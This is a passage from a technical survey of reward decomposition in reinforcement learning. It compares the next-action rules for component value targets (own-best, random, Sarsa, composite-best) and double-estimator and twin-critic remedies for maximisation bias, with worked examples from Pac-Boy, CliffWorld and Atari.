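for every state s and action a. This means that, for every component, no action is worse than losing one turn. They suggest resource scheduling as an example, where each component tracks one job, and working on another job only delays it. Most navigation tasks fail the condition, because moving towards one goal often means moving away from another. So do tasks that can end with some goals unfinished, like the two-goal example.

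They also give conditions under which a state in a deterministic task is not an attractor: the agent can undo every action with another action, no action in the state brings a negative reward, and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For an agent with four moves, the limit is 1/3. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 0.002% of its full amount. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the three-fruit problem has four moves and has no attractor until γ exceeds 0.5. Even without attractors, an agent may take a poor route to its goals.

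Lowering γ can stop the waiting, but it also changes the agent's objective. At γ = 0.5, the delivery robot scores waiting at 5, the road at 3.5 and the ramp at 6, so it delivers the parcel by the ramp, which was the worse route at the original γ of 0.9.

Laroche and colleagues tested this trade-off in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man game. The player moves around a maze with 75 possible fruit positions, each with a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The player gets 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of the two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit position had its own component. With separate Q-learning and γ = 0.9, the player went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost well but scored barely better than a simple linear Q-learner. With γ = 0.4 it played almost optimally, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good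 strategy in this game.

The low discount factor worked much less well when the rewards included zero-mean noise. At γ = 0.4, a fruit reward delayed by five steps is worth about 0.01 points, the same as the standard deviation of the smaller noise tested, so the player could not reliably detect distant fruits. An agent whose components all assumed the same next action could keep γ at 0.9, and it did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

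### Walking into a wall beside the treasure

The clearest experimental evidence comes from CliffWorld, a grid task small enough to solve exactly, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues built for *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Its reward has four components: cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar. The two treasures are worth 1 and 15 points. There is also a penalty for hitting a monster, which the paper gives as both −20 and −2. Cliffs, monsters and treasures end the episode, but gold does not. The best policy goes around the cliffs and past the monster to the larger treasure.

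The researchers compared HRA with two agents whose components share the same next action. One is a version of Sarsa, and the other uses the action with the highest composite value. Each component had its own linear network, whose only inputs were the agent's position, with one input per cell. This amounts to a table of values, so poor generalisation can't explain a failure. The discount factor was 0.99.

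The learning curves average five training runs, with ten test games at each point. Both agents with a shared next action learned the optimal policy, which the researchers confirmed against the exact solution, but HRA did not. The researchers also compared each agent's estimated component values with the true values for its current greedy policy. The difference fell to nearly zero for the other two agents but remained large for HRA. HRA's estimates were therefore a poor guide both to the rewards it would receive and to which actions it should choose.

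In the cell directly below the treasure, for example, the HRA agent should move up. Instead it moves right, hits the wall and stays in the same cell until the episode ends. The treasure component gives all the actions similar values, because at γ = 0.99 a one-step delay reduces the value of a 15-point treasure by only 0.15 points. The gold component gives moving up a value of 0, because that action ends the episode. It gives moving right a positive value, because the agent could still collect the gold after hitting the wall. Moving right therefore has the higher total, which counts both the gold and the treasure, so the agent keeps choosing it.

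Five runs on one small map can't show how common such failures are. But the mechanism matches the theory, and Juozapaitis and colleagues reported similar results when they made the agent's movements partly random. They also point out that HRA's greedy policy can perform arbitrarily poorly even with infinite training.

Their second experiment, on the spacecraft-landing task, is harder to interpret because HRA's failure to land may have had more than one cause. The other two agents learned to land safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse and eventually preferred crashing. Shortly before a crash, it left its engine off to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The researchers blame the separate optimisation of each component. However, they also found large positive values for components whose rewards are never positive. They traced these to small positive estimates that Adam,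 the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, produced early in training and that bootstrapping then amplified.

### Separate maxima also collect more noise

Real estimates are noisy, and learning the components separately increases the maximisation bias as well. Suppose there are four components with weights of 1 and four actions of equal value, and every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of four such errors averages 1.03. If each component takes its own maximum, the four biases add up:

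4 × 1.03 ≈ 4.1

If the agent adds the components first, the errors partly cancel. The sum has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, so the bias of a single maximum over the sum is

2 × 1.03 ≈ 2.1

With K equally noisy and independent components, the bias from maximizing each component separately is √K times as large as the bias from maximizing their sum. If all the components have the same error for each action, the errors don't cancel and both methods give 4.1. Separate maxima can never give the lower figure, because the sum of the maxima is always at least the maximum of the sum, for noisy estimates as well as exact ones.

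The difference is often larger in practice, because actions tie more often on a single component than on the total. On an empty road, for example, steering left, right or straight ahead may all have a crash value near 0, while going straight makes clearly more progress. The composite value then has little maximisation bias because one action is clearly best, but the update for the crash component still takes a maximum over three nearly equal noisy estimates.

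This inflation affects only actions that continue the task, since the target for a final action contains no maximum. With γ = 0.9, the separate maxima in the four-component example would add 3.7 points to every continuing action. Noise can therefore make an agent put off finishing the task even where the exact component values would not.

Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, prove a similar result for agents that split their actions instead of their rewards. A simulated dog, for instance, has 38 separate controls, and the agent learns a value called a utility for each setting of each control. If every utility has an independent error spread uniformly between −b and b, and the agent adds up the utilities, the expected bias in its target is

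γb Σ (n_i − 1)/(n_i + 1)

where n_i is the number of settings for control i. With four controls and three settings each, this is 2γb. An agent that learned one value for each of the 81 combinations, with errors of the same size, would have a bias of 0.98γb. The sum also has a higher variance.

The comparison with reward components is limited because an agent can choose the setting of each control independently, so the best settings together form an action it can take. There is therefore no sum-of-maxima error, and the extra bias comes only from noise. Ireland and Montana also show that averaging the utilities instead of adding them lowers the bias to 0.5γb in this example, and in their experiments averaging generally worked better. Averaging doesn't help with reward components that have fixed units, because dividing their sum by K reduces the bias and the action gaps by the same factor, so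 the agent makes the same choices.

### Why researchers still learn components separately

A component often depends on only a few features of the state. In Pac-Boy, the full state includes the positions of the player and both ghosts and the presence or absence of every fruit, which gives about 10²⁸ possible states. A component for one fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 152 combinations. Russell and Zimdars had already noted that splitting a task can greatly reduce the states and actions that each component needs. The full reduction is possible only if each component can be learned without regard to the others. The action with the highest summed value depends on all the fruits and the ghosts, so a component that takes that action into account needs information about them too.

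The separately optimal values can also be simpler functions. The value for a single fruit depends only on its distance, while the true composite value depends on the best order for collecting all the fruits, and five fruits have 120 possible orders. Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on the exact values of 1,000 random states from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. With perfect values, the true objective led to much better behaviour than the sum of separate optima. But after training on the limited data, the network did better with the sum, and it learned faster still with a separate output for each fruit. The advantage disappeared when γ was close to 1, where attractors made performance drop sharply.

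Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits in ten possible places. With the same network, HRA performed clearly better than DQN. It improved further when each head received only the agent's position and the status of its own fruit, while DQN did worse with that network. HRA also achieved above-human scores in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. However, the best version of HRA on the fruit task calculated component values as if the agent would act at random from the next step on, so all the components referred to the same future behaviour and there were no separate maxima. The result therefore supports splitting the reward more strongly than it supports giving each component its own Q-learning update.

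Disagreement between components can be useful during training. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near a target. They compared a single DQN with four separate ones whose values the agent added up, using the same total number of parameters. The single network needed a long period of random exploration to perform well, while the separate networks did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one component determines the action, the agent reaches states that the other components would not have led it to, so those components learn about new states. The separate networks also coped better when the researchers fixed one internal level at a value the agent had never experienced.

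The two agents differed in their objectives as well as their learning methods. The single network's reward depended on the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four deviations, while the separate rewards added up to a measure based on the sum of the squared deviations. Both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the best setting for the single network. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1% of its full amount, so the experiment did not test separate learning at the high discount factors where attractors are most likely.

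## Choosing the next action that each component's value assumes

Every bootstrapped target contains the value of some action in the next state. When an agent learns several component values, its designer has to decide which action to use. This choice determines whether the component values add up to a return that the agent can get.

There are four common rules for choosing the next action. In the table, s′ is the next state, n is the number of actions, and a⁺ is the action with the highest composite value in s′. The guarantees hold when the values are stored in a lookup table and there is enough exploration.

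| Next action | Target for component k | What the values converge to | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The component's own best | r_k + γ max Q_k(s′,a′) | The best return for each component alone | The sum is too high where components disagree | Waiting instead of finishing |
| Uniformly random | r_k + (γ/n) Σ Q_k(s′,a′) | The return from acting at random | The values describe a bad policy | Avoiding anything risky |
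| The one actually taken (Sarsa) | r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a′) | The return of the exploring policy | Needs actions from the current policy | Counting exploratory mistakes |
| Best for the composite value | r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a⁺) | The return of the optimal policy | Components need the full state | Maximisation bias from noise |

Laroche and colleagues call the own-best rule egocentric, the random rule agnostic and the composite-best rule empathic.

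The own-best rule produces the sum-of-maxima error and the attractors described in the previous section. Its advantage is that each component can be trained without information about the others. Laroche and colleagues explain that with this rule, each component's values converge under any fixed method of combining them, provided that the component's next local state depends only on its current local state and the action. The random rule has the same guarantee.

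### A uniformly random next action

Under the random rule, each component's target uses the average value of the next actions. Averaging each component's values and then adding the results gives the same number as adding the values first and then averaging, so the composite value is exactly the value of acting at random on the total reward. Van Seijen and colleagues prove this equality, which rules out both sum-of-maxima error and attractors.

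The agent takes the action with the highest composite value, but that value assumes it will act at random afterwards. The resulting policy is at least as good as acting at random but may be far from optimal.

Suppose a robot can step onto a plank. From there it can step forward and earn 10 points, or step off either side and lose 10. A competent robot would step forward, so with γ = 0.9, stepping onto the plank is worth 9 points. The random rule averages the three outcomes to −3.3, which gives stepping onto the plank a value of −3. The robot will therefore not step onto the plank if it can stay where it is and earn 0.

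### The action actually taken

With this rule, the separate learners that Russell and Zimdars studied reach a globally optimal policy together, which they generally don't with Q-learning.

The reason is easy to see by adding up the updates. With Sarsa, every component's target contains the value of the same action a′, the one the agent took next. If all the components use the same step size, then

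Σ w_k [r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a′)] = r + γ Q(s′,a′)

where r is the total reward and Q is the composite value. This is the ordinary Sarsa target for the total reward, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had never split the reward. Sarsa's usual conditions still apply. In particular, exploration has to fade if the policy is to become fully optimal.

In practice, designers often keep some exploration throughout training and switch it off afterwards. The values then describe the exploring policy rather than the one in use. Juozapaitis and colleagues regard this as a flaw for explaining the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent with four moves walks along a cliff edge and takes a random move 10% of the time. On each step, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping over the edge. With a penalty of 10 points for falling, the cliff component includes an expected loss of 0.25 points per step, although the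 greedy policy never falls.

Exploring less doesn't solve this, because the agent must sometimes try the rejected actions to learn accurate values for them. However, the error can be small. In CliffWorld, a Sarsa-like agent learned component values close to the correct ones.

Sarsa also doesn't work well with a replay memory, the store of past transitions from which deep networks usually learn, because an old transition records the next action of an old policy. For their deep version, Juozapaitis and colleagues replaced the recorded next action with one drawn from the current exploring policy. They found that this worked at least as well as updating only along the agent's current path.

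### The best action for the composite value

Decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ, evaluates the greedy policy while the agent explores. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents, treating each reward component as a team member. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives a vector of rewards and arrives in s′, an update has three steps:

1. For every action available in s′, add up the component values, with their weights if they have any.
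2. Find the action a⁺ with the highest total.
3. Move each Q_k(s,a) some fraction of the way towards r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a⁺). If s′ ends the task, the target is just r_k.

The proof that Laroche and colleagues give for the empathic rule shows why this works. Once the values stop changing, each component satisfies Q_k(s,a) = E[r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a⁺)]. Multiplying by the weights and adding up the components gives

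Q(s,a) = E[r + γ Q(s′,a⁺)] = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The second equality holds because a⁺ is defined as the action that maximises the composite value. The result is the standard equation for optimal values, which has only one solution, so the composite value is optimal. Under the own-best rule, the same addition would leave a separate maximum inside each component.

This argument covers only the total. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* for an agent that learns the joint probability distribution of all the components' returns. With a shared a⁺, the expected total converges to the optimal value. The components also matter to an auditor, because the total could be correct even if two of them had large errors that cancel.

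Juozapaitis and colleagues proved the stronger result for drQ, that every component value converges with probability 1 to its correct value under the optimal policy. This requires the agent to keep updating every action in every state, and the step sizes α to shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A constant step size of 0.1, which is common in practice, does not meet the step-size condition.

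The components are harder to analyse because a⁺ keeps changing early in training, which changes their targets. The total still converges, by the usual Q-learning proof. The rest of the argument is roughly that once every error in the total is smaller than half the smallest action gap, a⁺ stops changing, and each component only has to learn the value of a fixed policy.

An exact tie for the best action could undermine this last step. If taking the ramp used 2.9 units of the delivery robot's charge instead of 4, the ramp and the road would both be worth 7.1. The ramp's delivery value would still be 10 and the road's 9, so the way the agent broke the tie would change an earlier state's delivery value but not its total value.

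The deep version, drDQN, works like DQN with a separate output for each component. It uses an older copy of the network, called the target network, both to find a⁺ and to compute the component values at a⁺. It periodically replaces this copy with the current network. Using the same a⁺ for every component removes the sum-of-maxima error, but noise can still inflate the maximum over composite values (see the next section).

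### When components see only part of the state

The convergence proofs require every component to take the full state as input. Researchers often split a reward to avoid this, for example by giving the component for one fruit only the player's position.

The action a⁺ depends on the full game state, including parts that a component does not observe. In the same position, the player may go east in one game and west in another because of a ghost that the fruit component does not observe. The component stores only one value for that position, so it learns an average over the games it was trained on. If a ghost blocks the way in half of them, the learned value is too low when the way is clear and too high when it is blocked.

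Each component then in effect uses its own estimate of the next action. These estimates can differ, so the sum of the components' targets no longer gives the value of a single action, and the second equality in the proof fails. The averages also change whenever the policy does, so the values may never converge. Laroche and colleagues point out that local Sarsa learners have the same problem. The own-best and random rules avoid it because neither depends on the other components' values.

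Although the composite-best rule is not guaranteed to converge, Laroche and colleagues never saw it fail to do so in any of their experiments.

### The Pac-Boy comparison

The most direct comparison of three of the rules uses Pac-Boy, the fruit-collecting game from the previous section. Its maze has 76 positions in an 11 × 11 grid, and the player has four moves. A game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 steps. Games contain 37.5 fruits on average, so the highest possible average score is 37.5. A random player scores about −80.

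Laroche and colleagues gave each fruit and each ghost its own component, whose input covered only the player and that fruit or ghost. The components stored their values in tables. The researchers also trained two learners with a single value each, a linear Q-learner with the same inputs and DQN with an image of the maze. Training lasted 50 epochs of 20,000 moves, with 80 test games after each epoch.

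| Learner | γ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own best action | 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning; stays in the centre |
| Own best action | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random action | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely eats every fruit |
| Composite-best action | 0.9 | Near-optimal after about 10 epochs |

The random rule failed as expected from the plank example. Its player avoided the ghosts even when they were far away, because its values assumed random future moves that could run into them, so it often left the last fruits uneaten. The composite-best player also had some trouble with the last fruits. The own-best player at γ = 0.4 learned slightly faster than the composite-best player and finished its games about 20 moves sooner.

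DQN was still far from optimal, but this was not a fair test of having a single value. Standard DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the penalty for a ghost would be no larger than the reward for a fruit.

In the noisy-reward test from the previous section, the composite-best player did better with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 than the own-best player did with 0.01. The components saw only part of the state, so the composite-best rule's guarantee does not apply here, but the result still supports the rule. However, the test covered only one game, and the two players also had different discount factors.

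### Lowering the discount factor instead

The good result at γ = 0.4 suggests that lowering the discount factor is an easy way to fix an existing agent while keeping the own-best rule. Under the conditions given in the previous section, Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is not an attractor if γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions.

To see why, group the components by their favourite action, and let G be the total value of the most valuable group and R the total value of all the others. If the agent takes the top group's favourite action, that group keeps its full value. The other components lose at most two steps, one away and one back, so they keep at least γ² of theirs. Moving is therefore worth at least G + γ²R, while staying put is worth γ(G + R). Moving is at least as good whenever

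G ≥ γR

There are at most |A| − 1 other groups, and none is worth more than G, so R is at most (|A| − 1)G. A discount factor of 1/(|A| − 1) or less is therefore always low enough.

The four-move limit of 1/3 is exact for a player with an equally valuable fruit at the same distance in each direction. But a player can only stand still if one of its moves doesn't change its position, such as walking into a wall, so only three directions are useful. Laroche and colleagues therefore relax the condition for not getting stuck to γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 2), or 1/2 in Pac-Boy. The result at γ = 0.4, which is between the two limits, is consistent with the relaxed condition.

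A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.4, a reward of 15 points three steps later is worth 0.96 now, so the agent prefers 1 point immediately. This problem doesn't show up in Pac-Boy because all its fruits are worth the same, but it would in a task with a large reward at the end, such as delivering a parcel.

I think lowering γ is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. If a stuck agent starts finishing its task when γ is lowered, the sum-of-maxima error is a likely cause. Changing the next action that each component's value assumes fixes that error without changing the objective. Whatever γ the agent trains with, its designer should evaluate it with the original γ.

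### HRA in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and RD2

Van Seijen and colleagues introduce HRA with the own-best target, but their appendix shows that the agent behind HRA's best-known result, on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, used values for a player moving at random, with γ = 0.99. They reported that this agent scored 25,304 points from the standard starting position and 23,770 from random positions taken from human games. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning agents scored 6,673 and 2,251.

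For each position in a maze, the agent kept a table of the value of reaching it from every other position. Each pellet, fruit or ghost used the table for its current position, multiplied by the points at stake. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the negative value of the ghosts outweighed the value of the pellets, much as it did under the random rule in Pac-Boy. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything worth eating to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. After this change, the agent no longer ranked actions by a fixed weighted sum. The scores show that many small value tables can work very well, but they are not evidence for using separate maxima.

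*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) changes HRA in two ways. It learns how to split the reward by using only the total, whereas HRA needs a designer to split it by hand. In a small test game, an agent that found treasure worth 2 points while hitting a monster worth −2 received a total reward of 0, from which RD2 recovered components of about 1.92 and −1.84. RD2 also uses the composite-best next action, which Lin and colleagues chose to keep the optimal values the same.

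On several Atari games, RD2 learned from fewer frames than both Rainbow, a strong version of DQN, and an earlier method for learning how to split the reward. It started more slowly, while its reward components were still noisy. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how the next action is chosen, because the learned split could also account for the improvement.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

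Recent agents mostly use the same next action for every component. Many control robots with continuous movements, where finding the best of infinitely many actions is impractical. These agents train a separate policy network to choose actions, and each component's value assumes the action that this network would take next. This is close to Sarsa, except that the agent can draw a new next action from the network when it reuses an old transition.

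*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot with one value for each subgoal of a long task. Every subgoal's target uses the same next action, drawn from a single policy that maximises a weighted sum of the values. Learning improved even when the policy used only the final goal's value, which suggests that predicting several components can help a network even if they don't each choose their own best next action. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) also adds up values for intermediate goals, all defined under one policy.

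A method's name does not reliably indicate which rule it uses. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its agent as using HRA, but both of the agent's components, for the task and for grasping, use the acting policy's next action. The agent raised the success rate from 60% to 90% at moving a banana and from 25% to 95% at moving simulated blocks, with 20 test episodes per task. It also used a new way of training the gripper, so the split reward may account for only part of the improvement.

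*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) is even closer to Sarsa, because it learns each component's value along the agent's own trajectories. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) evaluates each component under a given policy and also splits it by when the rewards arrive.

*Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) still uses separate targets. Each of its value estimates learns with its own Q-learning update, and the agent mixes them only when it chooses an action. The estimates differ in their discount factors rather than their rewards, but they can still assume different next actions, so their mixture is not necessarily the value of any one policy.

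### A procedure for choosing

1. List what each component can see. If every component sees the full state and the actions are discrete, use the composite-best action. It needs only one extra sum per update, and it gives correct component values for the policy that the agent will follow.
2. If the actions are continuous, draw the next action from the current policy and use the same draw for every component.
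3. If the agent will keep exploring after deployment, use Sarsa. Its exploratory mistakes are then real costs, and the values should include them.
4. If the components have to work with partial information, try the composite-best action anyway and check that the values settle. Compare it with the own-best rule at a low γ, scoring both by total return at the original γ.
5. Keep the own-best rule at a high γ only if no action can set any component back by more than a lost turn, as in some scheduling tasks. The random rule is a reasonable baseline where a wrong move is cheap.

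The quickest way to check which rule an existing agent uses is to find where its code picks the next action. If the code takes a maximum separately for each component before adding the values up, the agent uses the own-best rule.

### One update by hand

Suppose the delivery robot is in a warehouse one step from the depot. Driving to the depot uses 1 unit of charge, γ is 0.9 and both weights are 1. At the depot, the ramp has component values of 10 for delivery and −4 for energy, and the road has 9 and −1.9. The robot estimates that driving to the depot is worth 8 for delivery and −2 for energy, a total of 6. It drives there and updates these two estimates with a step size of 0.1.

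Under the own-best rule, the delivery component uses the ramp and the energy component uses the road. Under the composite-best rule, both use the road, because its total of 7.1 is higher than the ramp's 6.

| | Own best action | Composite-best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery target | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Energy target | −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71 | −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71 |
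| Total target | 6.29 | 5.39 |
| New delivery estimate | 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.1 | 8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 8.01 |
| New energy estimate | −2 − 0.1 × 0.71 = −2.071 | −2 − 0.1 × 0.71 = −2.071 |
| New total | 6.029 | 5.939 |

The true value of driving to the depot is 5.39, so the old total of 6 was too high. The composite-best update lowers that total, while the own-best update raises it further. If the robot could instead hand the parcel to a courier in the warehouse for 6 points, it should do so. But after enough own-best updates, it would value the drive at 6.29 and choose to drive, earning 0.61 points less than it would by using the courier.

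## Double estimators, twin critics and ensembles for several components

Sharing the next action across components removes the sum-of-maxima error but not maximisation bias. The usual remedy for maximisation bias is to train a second set of estimates. Most research on this remedy concerns a single reward, and each method can be extended to several components in more than one way.

### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

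With four lanes worth 9 each and errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the delivery robot's highest estimate averaged 10.03. The robot can avoid this overestimation by learning a second set of estimates from different experience. It picks a lane with the first set and uses that lane's estimate from the second. The error in that second estimate had no effect on the choice, so the estimate averages 9.

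Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, turns this into a learning rule. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and after each move it updates one of them at random. If it updates A, the target is

target = r + γ Q^B(s′,a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q^A(s′,a′)

To update B, it swaps the two tables.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. If the lanes have different values, table A sometimes picks a worse lane, and table B then gives an unbiased estimate of that lane's lower value. With two lanes worth 9 and 8 and the same noise, an ordinary maximum averages 9.20. Double Q-learning picks the worse lane 24% of the time, so its estimate averages 8.76, slightly further from the true maximum of 9.

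Li and colleagues ran Double Q-learning on the single-state task described earlier, where every action is worth 0. Its highest estimate ended up below 0, and lower with 80 actions than with 20. Picking the wrong action can't explain this, because all the actions are equally good. The researchers attribute it to growing disagreement between the two tables. Their own method uses one table to shortlist K actions and the other to pick the best of these and estimate its value. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with every action on the shortlist it becomes ordinary Q-learning on two tables, so a designer can adjust the bias in small steps by changing K. In the game *Asterix*, the method's average return was at least 53% higher than that of the methods they compared it with.

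Double DQN is a version of the double estimator for deep networks that needs less computation. It picks the next action with the current network and values it with the target network, the older copy that DQN already keeps. Since the copy has much the same errors as the current network, this removes only part of the bias. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games.

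### Extending the pair to a vector

With several components, the agent can pick the next action by composite value under one set of estimates and take every component's value from the other:

a⁺ = the action with the highest Σ w_k Q_k^A(s′,a′)

target_k = r_k + γ Q_k^B(s′,a⁺)

The weighted sum of these targets is r + γ Q^B(s′,a⁺), the ordinary Double Q-learning target for the total reward. If the errors in B have zero mean and are independent of those in A, B's estimate of each component's value at a⁺ is unbiased.

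Suppose four actions are equally good, and the estimation errors have standard deviations of 3 points in component 1 and 0.5 in component 2. An agent that uses the same estimates to choose an action and to value it overestimates the next composite value by 3.13 points on average, with 3.05 of those points in component 1. If the agent values the chosen action with a second, independent set of estimates, the average error is zero in both components.

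Running Double Q-learning separately for each component, with a separate a* for each, would be a mistake because it would deal with the noise but bring back the sum-of-maxima error.

Double DQN extends in the same way, with the current network selecting a⁺ and the target network supplying all the component values. The published version of drDQN uses its target network for both steps. Selecting a⁺ with the current network instead would add one forward pass through that network per update, so it is an easy first change to try.

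*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023), a paper on treatment decisions in critical care, combines a sparse main reward with several intermediate ones. Its agent also uses double Q-learning with vector-valued networks, the second of which serves as the target network.

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) describes a vector form of Double DQN for an agent that takes the weights as an input. It multiplies each action's composite value by the cosine similarity between the weights and the component values, then picks the next action with the highest product. This favours actions whose values are in roughly the same proportions as the weights. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first action has values of 0.9 and 1, and the second has values of 0.1 and 10. The second action has the higher composite value, 1.09 against 0.91, but the first has the higher product,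 0.68 against 0.13.

The purpose is to stop an objective with large numbers from dominating. But if the weights express what the designer wants, the agent learns the value of the wrong next action. The convergence proof also has a gap, because one step assumes the chosen action has the highest composite value, which is false in the example. Rescaling the objectives and choosing weights for the new units would solve the original problem without changing the rule.

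### Deep Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games

Double DQN borrows one idea from Double Q-learning but trains only one network. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the full Double Q-learning method, using a network with two output heads on shared hidden layers. Each head trains on its own batches of stored experience, with targets that use the other head's values.

The method was trained for 50 million steps on each of 57 games, with five runs per game. It outperformed Double DQN in 47 games and reduced overestimation in 42. Its scores relative to human players, averaged over the middle half of all runs, were 31% higher than Double DQN's. It also updated its network half as often, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement, since updating Double DQN half as often did not help.

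The researchers then made the two estimates more independent. With two separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the agent often underestimated values, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. A design that shared only the early layers did about as well as the original, with a 32% advantage. On a smaller set of 11 games, the researchers also gave each estimate its own store of experience. This reduced overestimation further, but performance fell slightly with shared layers and substantially with separate networks.

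The least biased agent therefore did not perform best. Sharing layers makes the two heads' errors more alike, which weakens the correction, but it also helps the network learn. For a decomposed reward, each head would need one output per component, all on the same shared layers. The Atari experiments did not split the reward, so it is unknown whether the same compromise works best with a decomposed reward.

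### Twin critics and the lower estimate

Agents with continuous controls, such as robots, usually have two kinds of network: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their values. Training adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic gives high values. This has much the same effect as taking a maximum over actions, although the target contains no explicit maximum.

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved under some assumptions that this causes overestimation. They also measured it in two simulated walking tasks by comparing the critic's estimates in 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes. The estimates of DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, were clearly too high.

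The existing remedies worked poorly. Because the actor changes slowly, the current and older networks were too similar for Double DQN's approach to help much. Two actors with two critics did better, but some overestimation remained, since both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's values. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which trains twin critics and uses the lower estimate:

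target = r + γ min(Q¹(s′,a′), Q²(s′,a′))

Both critics learn from this target. The action a′ comes from the actor, with a little random noise added. The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often than the critics. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also takes the minimum of two critics.

How far the minimum undershoots depends on how the agent chose the action. Suppose the actor at the square picks the lane that the first critic rates highest. The first critic overestimates that lane by 1.03 points on average, while the second critic's error averages zero. The lower of the two errors is their sum minus the higher one, and the higher one is the largest of five independent errors, which averages 1.16. The lower estimate is therefore off by 1.03 − 1.16 = −0.13 points on average, at 8.87, so the minimum works well when the actor has exploited the first critic's errors. If the actor instead picks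 a lane without regard to the estimates, the minimum is too pessimistic, by 0.56 points on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues also removed or replaced the minimum while keeping the rest of TD3. These are the average returns over ten runs:

| Version of TD3 | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower of twin critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
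| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The minimum made an enormous difference on Ant and a large one on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it slightly reduced the return.

### Two ways to take the minimum

With component values, "the lower estimate" can mean two things. Suppose twin critics estimate two components of the same action, both with a weight of 1:

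| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First critic | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Second critic | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Lower estimate of each component | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Everything from the critic with the lower total | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The component-by-component rule gives a total of 9, which is 3 points too low and lower than either critic's own total. The composite rule gives the correct total of 12, but component 1 is still 2 points too high and component 2 is 2 points too low. The agent's ranking of actions depends only on the total, but these errors would mislead anyone reading the component values.

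For non-negative weights, the first rule can never give a higher total than the second:

Σ w_k min_j Q_k^j ≤ min_j Σ w_k Q_k^j

where j numbers the critics. This is the sum-of-maxima inequality upside down. Each component takes its most pessimistic critic, and no single critic may be that pessimistic about everything.

The difference grows with the number of components. Suppose there are ten, each with a weight of 1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. For an action that the agent did not choose for its high estimate, the first rule underestimates the value by 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 points on average. Under the second rule, the total's error has a standard deviation of √10 = 3.16 points, so the average underestimate is 0.56 × 3.16 = 1.8 points.

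If the undershoot were the same for every next action, it would not change the ranking of actions that continue the task. But an action that ends the task has no next value to lower. With γ = 0.9, the first rule would therefore lower the value of continuing by 5.1 points relative to ending, and the second by 1.6. A robot with many reward components that uses a component-by-component minimum may end episodes too early, whereas separate maxima cause procrastination.

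When one component is much noisier than the rest, the rules differ less. With standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the undershoot is 1.97 points under the first rule and 1.72 under the second, composite rule. Nearly all the difference is in component 2, which the first rule lowers by 0.28 points and the second by 0.05. The composite rule in effect lowers each component in proportion to its contribution to the noise in the total, just as maximisation inflates them.

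### SAC-D

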